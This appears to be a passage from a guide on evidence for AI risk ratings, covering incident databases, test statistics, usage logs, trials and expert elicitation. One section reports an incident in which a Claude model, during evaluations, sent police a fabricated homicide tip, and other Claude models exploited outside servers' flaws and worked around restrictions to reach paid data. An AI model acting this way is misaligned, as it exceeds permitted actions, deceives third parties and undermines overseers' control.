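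Sorting events into categories also requires judgement. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incident reports into 20 kinds of risk or mark them as irrelevant, then checked samples by hand. About 93% of the reports in the most reliable categories belonged there, compared with only 13% in the category for attacks on the stored data that a model searches for answers. A rating based on that category's raw count would therefore rest mostly on reports that don't belong in it.

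Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, divide evidence into four tiers:

| Tier | Method | Example or condition |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Direct measurement | Official records of vehicle crashes |
| **2** | Combining partial sources | A census and a survey, used together to estimate how many people meet AI voice scams |
| **3** | Expert elicitation | Experts give a plausible range because no usable figures exist |
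| **4** | Abstaining | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree |

An estimate gets the tier of its weakest part. If a company measures its failure rate directly but guesses how many people use the system, the result is no more reliable than the guess.

Few risk matrices allow a rater to abstain, and more should, because a single level hides a range wider than a factor of 100. But an empty cell must not count as a low rating. Similarly, under MIL-STD-882E, skipped tests do not count as a low rating for critical software.

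### What each kind of record can support

| Record | Use for the likelihood scale | Use for the severity scale | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reports** | A minimum number of events | How bad the reported cases were | No count of uses, and many cases go unreported |
| **Tests** | A failure rate under test conditions | Little | Real users and surroundings differ |
| **Usage logs** | The number of uses | Little | What people did after the conversation |
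| **Controlled trials** | How far the system changes what people can do | Effects that researchers can safely measure | Small samples and ageing models |

No single row provides enough evidence for a complete rating. For example, a company could use tests and logs to estimate how likely the chatbot is to make an error, and incident reports to see how badly similar errors have hurt people.

### Incident databases and the missing denominator

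Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect mainly news reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a raw count from these databases combines how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI systems, and how often each use does harm. If the count doubles in a year, a change in any of the three could be the reason. The databases also overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or private harms.

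A database can still give a lower bound, because the true number of cases can't be smaller than the number on record. Mengesha and colleagues show how far this bound may fall below the true number. They estimated how many US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm were harmful, meaning that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The last row of the table divides that estimate by their estimate of all US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm.

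| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

For 2024, the estimate is about a million times the recorded number, a difference of six levels on a scale where each level is ten times the one below. The huge rise in recorded cases in 2025 came from two entries, one of which was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

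The estimates come mostly from OpenAI's figures. The company reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from its other data that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They applied these percentages to all chatbots. However, OpenAI measured ChatGPT's responses in conversations it described as challenging, so the percentages probably overstate the harm in ordinary ones. The trend is more reliable than the totals, provided the overstatement was similar in both years.

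The trend shows why a database needs a count of uses beside it. Harmful responses rose by two thirds while conversations tripled, so harm per conversation fell. A rater would therefore lower the likelihood if measuring it per conversation but raise it if measuring it per year. Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability to this pattern of growing use and falling harm per use, allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the exposure figures. They gave 10% to use and harm per use both rising, and considered the remainder too close to call.

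New reporting laws will fill only part of the gap in documented evidence. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, who do not have to combine or publish the reports.

### How reliably people and models code severity

Incident reports are more useful for rating severity than likelihood, because a news story usually describes who suffered and how. Somebody still has to translate that description into a severity level. People had classified only 214 cases in the AI Incident Database under CSET's harm taxonomy when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses a language model to rate each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for ten kinds of harm. Its scale adds numerical criteria to CSET's.

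To test how far such ratings can be trusted, MIT had two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rate ten incidents independently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.31 for their agreement on severity, which is conventionally considered "fair". Weighted kappa penalises large differences more than small ones. The analysts in the airbag factory agreed about as poorly on severity, though their agreement was measured differently.

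The low kappa may exaggerate the disagreement. Most incidents cause only a few of the ten kinds of harm, so most ratings are probably 1. When nearly all ratings are the same, kappa can be low even if two people usually choose the same level. Ten incidents is also a very small sample.

MIT found that several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is an easy test to pass because the reviewers reached the consensus by discussing their mistakes. The consensus should contain fewer errors than either reviewer's first answers, so a model can match it more closely than the reviewers matched each other without being better than a person. Models also differ in how consistently they answer. Across all of MIT's classification tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time and Claude Haiku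 4.5 only 69%, although Haiku was among the best at matching the consensus on severity.

Some severity codes are more reliable than others. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* notes that tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, is easier to detect than intangible harm, and that data about it are more consistent. A company can reasonably use the tracker's codes to find comparable injuries, but it should read the original reports before basing a decision on a code for discrimination or privacy.

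### Ranking harms from incident records

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to rank kinds of harm without putting numbers on severity. They use 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation names a kind of harm and the group that suffered it. They put nine groups in order of severity, from artists and content creators at level 1 to the general public at level 9. For each kind of harm, they plot the cumulative share of annotations against the severity level. The area under this curve is that harm's score, called AIH.

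The area reduces to a simple formula. If there are *M* levels and a share *f*ₖ of the annotations is at level *k*, then:

AIH = Σ *f*ₖ × (*k* − ½) ÷ *M* = (average level − ½) ÷ *M*

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, which corresponds to an average level of about 8.2 out of 9. Physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51, or an average level of about 5.1.

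Vei and colleagues chose an ordinal method to avoid assuming that the steps between levels are equal, but their formula averages the levels, which requires that assumption. If half the cases of one harm are at level 1 and half at level 9, while all the cases of another are at level 6, the second harm gets the higher score, 0.61 against 0.5. This order would be wrong if level 9 were a thousand times as bad as level 6.

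More fundamentally, the levels describe the victims instead of the damage, so a minor annoyance to the general public gets level 9 and the loss of an artist's livelihood gets level 1. Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and invite users to choose another, but the choice largely determines the result. Depending on the order, political and economic harm can score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86, and financial harm from 0.35 to 0.67, so the harm at the top of the list could fall to the bottom.

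Vei and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changed when they swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups or deleted a fifth of the annotations at random. So small disagreements about the order have little effect on the ranking. But random deletion is a weak test of incident data, because the cases missing from a repository are not a random sample.

A follow-up, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), replaced the groups of victims with actual severity ratings and analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. Malicious content ranked first and environmental harm last on the AIH score for direct harm. The two swapped places on the paper's new index, which combines direct, indirect and inferred harm.

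The new index measures how unevenly a harm's incidents are spread over the five severity levels. It would be 0.462 if every incident had the same level. Environmental harm scores 0.461, so nearly all its incidents share one level. That level is 1, because environmental harm has an AIH score of 0.25, which is what the formula gives on the tracker's scale of 0 to 5 when every incident is rated 1. Environmental harm tops the list because almost none of the recorded incidents did more than negligible damage to the environment.

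Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, but they still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention. Ranking categories by these values would be a poor way to set priorities, and the plain counts are more useful for a risk matrix. For direct financial harm, for instance, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1 and only 10 have a rating of 5. These counts cover only reported incidents, so they can inform the severity scale but cannot show how likely a loss is per use.

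### New threats and threats that defences stop

A shortage of incidents can mean that a harm is rare, that safeguards are working, or that the threat is too new to have a record. Lambros and Wilson, who work on the software security non-profit OWASP's Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models, found cases of all three when they compared incidents with a ranking by security practitioners. About 29 practitioners had scored the candidate risks.

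The two rankings agreed only weakly. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so agreement no better than chance remains possible. These were among the largest differences:

| Risk | Rank by practitioners | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that hijack a model) | 1 | 12 |
| Poisoning of an AI agent's stored memory | 4 | 16 |
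| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |

Lambros and Wilson think prompt injection has few recorded incidents partly because developers actively defend against it. In that case, the incidents reflect residual risk, while the practitioners seem to have been considering the size of the threat. Memory poisoning is new, and public records do not yet fully reflect it. Misinformation ranks high among incidents partly because the category includes many deepfakes that practitioners would put in another category or would not consider a security weakness.

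The published list gives the practitioners' votes three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because stronger AI classifiers did not improve on the incident ranking. But the classifiers only relabelled incidents, so this result doesn't show that the practitioners were right. For a new threat, a rater should write "no record yet" instead of "rare" and look for evidence from tests.

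### What a test without failures can support

Testers often find no failures. A short test would probably miss a rare failure, so this result does not justify recording the likelihood as zero.

The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test follows from the earlier formula for the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate per trial. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

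(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A thousand trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If a company applied the numerical ranges of MIL-STD-882E to each conversation, this result would justify no level lower than "occasional". The company would need about 3,000 failure-free trials for "remote" and about 3 million for "improbable". A test with a few failures still gives an upper limit on the rate, about 4.7 ÷ *n* for one failure in *n* trials and about 6.3 ÷ *n* for two.

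The limit holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the testers ask 50 different questions 20 times each, and the chatbot nearly always answers the same question in the same way. They have run 1,000 trials but learned about as much as from 50, so the limit is close to 6%. The limit also rises, from 3 ÷ *n* to 3.75 ÷ *n*, if the person or program checking the answers notices only 80% of the dangerous ones. Once the developers have corrected the model's answers to a set of questions, a clean result on the same questions shows little about new ones.

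Even a well-designed test may not resemble real use closely enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the link between test results and actual harm as an unsolved problem. Real tasks often have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure. Most assessments test one model in isolation, and few go beyond basic attempts to provoke bad behaviour by involving a representative number of people.

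### Counting uses with logs

Usage logs record the number of uses, which incident databases lack. They also show what people use a system for, which can make testing far more efficient. Suppose the chatbot's logs show that 1% of its ten million daily conversations concern doses, and that it gives dangerous doses only in those conversations. If a thousand trials with dosage questions produce no dangerous answers, the rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.3% of those 100,000 conversations, or 300 a day.

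To show that fewer than one in a million of all conversations end in a dangerous answer, the company needs to show a rate below one in 10,000 for the dosage questions. That takes 30,000 trials without a dangerous answer, compared with 3 million if conversations were drawn at random from the whole log. The smaller number depends on dosage questions being 1% of conversations, so the rating should cite the log and its dates as well as the test.

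Outsiders can rarely make this calculation. Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymous usage statistics, but that developers disclose little overall. Records of how people use particular applications are inconsistent and may raise privacy problems. Logs also end with the conversation, so a company would have to ask parents or work with a poisons hotline to learn what happened next.

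### Controlled trials and the age of the evidence

A controlled trial can show whether an AI system changes what people are able to do. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help untrained people with laboratory work that might be misused. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks without human guidance. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Access to the models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks.

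The trial is much better evidence than a model's performance on a written biology exam, because people had to do the physical work themselves. It informs only the first step of the likelihood calculation described earlier, the probability that a model can give significant help. The models ran without the filters developers use to block dangerous requests, so the result reflects the risk without that safeguard.

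"No significant difference" is also a weaker finding than "no difference". If the groups were about equal in size and AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 153 people would miss the effect more often than not. A rater should use the range of effects consistent with the data, as they would use the upper limit for a clean test.

The evidence is also limited to the best models available in mid-2025. The paper appeared in February 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. The finding remains true of the models in the trial, but it is only a starting point for rating a current model, because a rater who relies on it is judging that the new model is no more helpful. Large trials take months, so future trials will have the same problem. A company can reduce it by giving the old and new models the same quick test. If the new model scores much higher, the trial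 no longer supports a low rating for the new model.

### Incidents that surface months later

Records of incidents can arrive long after the event. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

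Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report, published on 9 October. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the website contained no description. The report also covers cases in which Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

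Anyone who rated this risk in August or September would have seen a clean record for the police form. The delay matters because a version of the 3 ÷ *n* rule also applies to time. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, a year without one supports only the claim that the rate is below three a year. If incidents can take three months to come to light, the most recent three months don't yet count as clean, which leaves nine months and raises the limit to four a year. A company should record when each incident happened and when somebody noticed it, and leave the most recent period out of its calculation.

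The case also shows why a severity rating should not depend only on what happened. The police flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it on, so the actual harm was small. A more convincing message might have led detectives to follow a false lead or suspect an innocent person. The rater should record the actual outcome and separately rate a worse but credible one. Because the model acted during a test, a company that counts only its customers' conversations would leave out both the incident and the exposure that led to it.

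### Replacing scores with observable criteria

When a system has no incidents, logs or relevant trials, a company can still document facts about how it built and uses the system. Murphy and Matthews (2026) propose 64 such factors in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. To rate the likelihood of a biased decision, an assessor asks whether anyone has tested the system for bias, how diverse the affected population is, and how often bias incidents have occurred before. They argue that these smaller questions leave less room for optimism and for the influence of a first guess than asking directly how likely a biased decision is.

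Their rule of thumb starts each rating at 1 and adds a level for every factor that applies. In their example, a system that could expose sensitive data has many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data. These three factors raise the severity to at least 4 out of 5. The assessor then combines the ratings, each from 1 to 5:

Risk = likelihood × severity × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

The questions are an improvement because a reviewer can check whether a bias test exists. The scoring is less convincing. It weights every factor equally, so very valuable data add as much to the severity as very sensitive data. Four factors are enough to reach the top of the scale, so a longer checklist will tend to produce higher ratings. An assessor also still has to decide how many users count as "many".

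The formula multiplies ordinal levels, which has the faults described earlier, and its last term adds another fault. Controls with the top rating of 5 reduce the risk score to zero, even for a likely catastrophe, although no safeguard removes a risk completely. Controls with the lowest rating of 1 still reduce the score by a fifth.

Murphy and Matthews present the rule as a supplement to subject expertise and say that the framework still needs testing in real organisations. There is not yet evidence on whether systems with more of these factors cause more harm, so a company can use the factors to decide where to look more closely, but not yet to justify placing a harm in the 0.1% level rather than the 1% level.

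A company with many AI systems could begin to test which factors are linked to incidents. It could record the factors for each system before launch and, after a year or two, compare the number of incidents per million uses. It could then drop any factor that makes no difference. If systems without a bias test have five times as many complaints as the others, the company has a documented reason to rate the next untested system higher.

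## Expert opinion as the basis for a rating

A company's logs and complaints record only what has already happened. To rate anything else, the company has to ask experts, and it needs some idea of how reliable their answers are before it uses them to assign a likelihood rating.

### When records run out

A new AI system has no history of its own, and the history of older systems may not apply to it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI changes too quickly for the frequency and severity of past incidents to predict future harm. Tests of a practical size will usually miss very rare failures. Some harms, such as people losing control of an AI system, have no precedent, so nobody can calculate how often they happen.

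Some likelihoods remain unknown even after the event. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives the example of an attacker with certain skills trying to get past certain defences. If one attempt succeeds, the probability of success could still have been 10% or 90%.

When other data don't exist, organisations can use elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements. Colson and Cooke (2018) note in *Expert Elicitation* that this lack of data also leaves little to check the experts against.

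### The Delphi method

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. The organisers give every expert the same briefing and question. Each expert answers alone, with a probability and written reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymised summary of the answers and the arguments for higher and lower values. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds are over.

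Anonymity stops a famous professor's answer from counting for more than a junior colleague's. The feedback also helps people notice when they have misread the question.

The method is slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, three rounds typically take three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A risk study of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts over several years.

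A modified version of the Delphi method, called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), lets the experts talk to each other. They answer alone, discuss the question to share evidence and clear up ambiguities, then answer alone again. The organisers combine the final answers mathematically and do not ask for a consensus. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which this kind of discussion made answers more accurate.

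The other validation evidence for Delphi is indirect, because a standard Delphi study has no questions with known answers. Its results can show that the experts agreed, but not that they were right. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study that used a rival method, criticises Delphi for forcing agreement. This criticism is too harsh on versions that report the remaining disagreement, but the pilot by Murray and colleagues shows why agreement can mislead.

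In one study, two separate groups of security experts estimated, before and after a discussion, how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with help from AI models of different abilities. For a model that could solve one difficult security puzzle, the first group's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. In the second group, estimates of 32% and 35% both became 33%. The estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points.

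Only five experts answered that question, so the example is weak evidence by itself. Still, a company that had consulted only one of the two groups would have seen near-unanimous agreement. Splitting a panel in two takes almost no extra effort and shows how much the agreement depends on which experts were chosen.

### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, also called the Classical Model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, which applied it to drug-resistant infections, explains the main steps:

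1. The analysts write the questions they need answered. They add calibration questions from the same field, whose true answers they know or will soon learn.
2. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
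3. The analysts score each expert's statistical accuracy on the calibration questions.
4. They also score how informative the expert's answers are. Narrow ranges score higher than wide ones.
5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and usually give no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off.
6. They combine the experts' probability distributions for the real questions, using these weights.

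A company preparing a panel on the medicines chatbot can look up some of the figures it might otherwise ask for, such as how many of last month's dosage questions concerned infants or how many answers its filter blocked.

The accuracy score measures how often the truth fell in each part of an expert's ranges. The three values divide the possibilities into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *N* is the number of questions, *p*ᵢ the expected share in part *i* and *s*ᵢ the actual share, the analysts calculate:

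*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ × ln(*s*ᵢ ÷ *p*ᵢ)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance, which the analysts read from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two invented experts who each answered ten questions:

| | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
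| **Expected** | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| **Expert A** | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| **Expert B** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 |

Expert B's ranges should have contained nine in ten of the true answers, but they contained only half. Expert A would get about 96% of the weight even if B's narrow ranges were twice as informative as A's.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can give a range that none of them believes. If one expert's range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6. Combining the full distributions keeps both possibilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a case in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle values was 533, while the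 middle of their combined distribution was close to 200.

### How well Cooke's method performs

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level, meaning a well-calibrated person would score that badly less than one time in twenty. Professional standing is therefore weak evidence that someone's stated ranges are reliable.

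Researchers tested the weighting by setting the weights with 80% of the calibration questions in each study and using the rest to compare the weighted panel with an equally weighted one. The weighted panel scored better in 42 of the 49 studies. They also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to see whether the differences between experts were just luck. The real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 studies, compared with the two or three studies expected by luck.

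Much of the benefit remains when all experts are weighted equally. When panels averaged their middle values, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as with equally weighted ones. The paper calls the first figure a 65% reduction in error, but the reduction is about 39%, compared with about 32% for equal weights. A company without good calibration questions should therefore still ask for ranges and combine the full distributions.

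The method has weaknesses too. The weighted panels did better because their ranges were narrower, but their average accuracy score on the test questions was somewhat lower (0.43 against 0.54). Weights can be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, seven of the 20 experts had either all the weight or none, depending on which calibration questions the analysts used. Cooke also has an interest in the success of his own method.

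For AI, the bigger problem is that skill on the calibration questions may not carry over to the real ones. Colson and Cooke acknowledge in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that true out-of-sample validation is rarely possible. An expert who can estimate how many answers a filter blocks may have no special insight into whether an AI system will escape human control.

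### The MIT and Queensland panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

The researchers ran three online rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. In the later rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and other people's anonymous comments, and could change their own ratings.

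Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the expert divided 100 points among five severity levels to show how bad the harm was likely to be over the next five years. An expert who assigned 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points to the levels, in order from negligible to catastrophic, believed there was a 15% chance of catastrophe. Their average severity would be 3.15 on a scale of 1 to 5.

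The experts did this twice. In the first scenario, organisations and governments carried on as usual. In the second, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These were the five risks with the highest average severity if nothing changed:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
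| **Dangerous capabilities** | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| **Competitive dynamics** (unsafe racing between developers or states) | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| **Power centralization** | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| **False information** | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, which could mean more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

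The second scenario is hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately kept its description short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. A company that asks a panel about residual risk should list the safeguards it has in mind.

### What the percentages mean

The MIT and Queensland researchers warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Nobody has checked whether events that these experts consider 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The researchers also say small changes to the severity levels could move a risk across the 10% threshold, which they chose only as a reference point.

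The interval from 16.9% to 26.4% shows only how much the average might vary with another sample of similar experts, so it does not solve this problem. If such experts tend to be too pessimistic, the whole interval will be too high.

An average can also hide how much people disagree. If a quarter of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 80% and everyone else put it at 2%, the average would be 21.5%, an estimate that no panelist gave. The researchers report that their experts disagreed sharply over how many points to give the catastrophic level. A likelihood rating from a panel should therefore show the spread of answers beside the average.

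Combining the 24 risks as if they were independent would also be a mistake. The researchers did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and the categories overlap. For example, an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The percentages can be added, however, because the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level is the sum of their probabilities, even when the risks are linked. The sum is at least 2.5, which, taken literally, means the panel expected two or three of the 24 risks to cause a catastrophe by late 2030. If none does, the panel will look too pessimistic, but that result alone would not prove that it was, because linked risks may cause catastrophes all together or not at all.

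### Why forecasting tournaments give lower figures

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities for AI catastrophes by 2030 than the Delphi panel did, between 0.01% and 0.35%. The MIT and Queensland researchers point out that the tournaments set a much higher threshold for catastrophe. One tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people, while the panel's catastrophic level began at a million deaths and included financial and political disasters.

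The panel's 21.5% falls in level 8 of the nine-level likelihood scale by Wisakanto and colleagues, and the tournament figures fall in levels 5 and 6. Both could be right, because they describe harms of different severity. Copying the percentages into a risk register without their severity thresholds would make them appear to disagree by a factor of 60 to 2,000.

The threshold may not explain the whole difference. The researchers cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Finding out how much of the gap comes from the threshold and how much from the people would require asking both groups the same question.

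### Who joins a panel

The researchers recruited experts through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 took part. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend hours on a survey about its dangers, which the researchers say could have raised the estimates.

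Survey estimates can depend heavily on who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a small survey of people who chose to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was about 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The two surveys differed in wording, answer format and date, so self-selection explains only part of the gap. Still, on a likelihood scale with tenfold steps, a gap of this size moves a risk by one level.

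The Delphi experts also rated risks in their own specialisms. Someone who already fears AI-designed weapons is more likely to study them, and years of studying them may increase the fear. This also weakens the ranking, because a different group rated each risk. Environmental harm had 34 raters and lack of transparency had 163, so differences between the risks' ratings may partly reflect differences between the raters.

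The researchers chose specialists because generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a good reason to ask specialists how a harm could happen and what would make it worse, but a weaker reason to trust their probabilities, because the calibration studies show that knowing a subject and judging odds are separate skills. A future panel could have every expert rate the same two or three risks in addition to their own, so that the organisers could see which groups generally give higher ratings and adjust for it.

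Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts. The Delphi study was more careful than a mailed survey because it had three rounds with feedback and written reasons. But it had no calibration questions, so readers cannot tell which of its experts were well calibrated.

### How AI forecasts have turned out

Some AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

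| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons. The case for preferring specialists is therefore stronger for AI progress than for forecasting in general.

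Individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. Group medians were much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that they beat the trend forecast. An AI company that asks a panel how capable its next model will be should include a trend forecast alongside the panel's answer.

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. At first, machine learning researchers and superforecasters both guessed too low. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

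More recent forecasts of test scores have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, with what happened by the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
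| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on two of the tests but were off by a factor of two on revenue and three on public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. One such outcome doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but Epoch AI found that many forecasters had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

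A likelihood estimate that assumes a certain level of AI capability can become too low within a year or two. The rating should state that assumption so that the company knows to review the rating when a model exceeds that level.

None of these results show who is right about catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought long-term disasters were. A company therefore can't assume that the most accurate short-term forecasters also have the best views on extinction.

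### Estimating probabilities from test scores

Developers have many test scores and few estimates of harm, so some researchers ask experts to estimate harm from the scores. In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues gave the experts five security puzzles from Cybench, ordered by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve and estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to that model would successfully create and deploy malware. The probability without AI was 25%.

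The experts estimated it at 30% to 35% with the models available in early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. By the end of that year, the best score on Cybench had reached 82%, so the higher estimates became more relevant.

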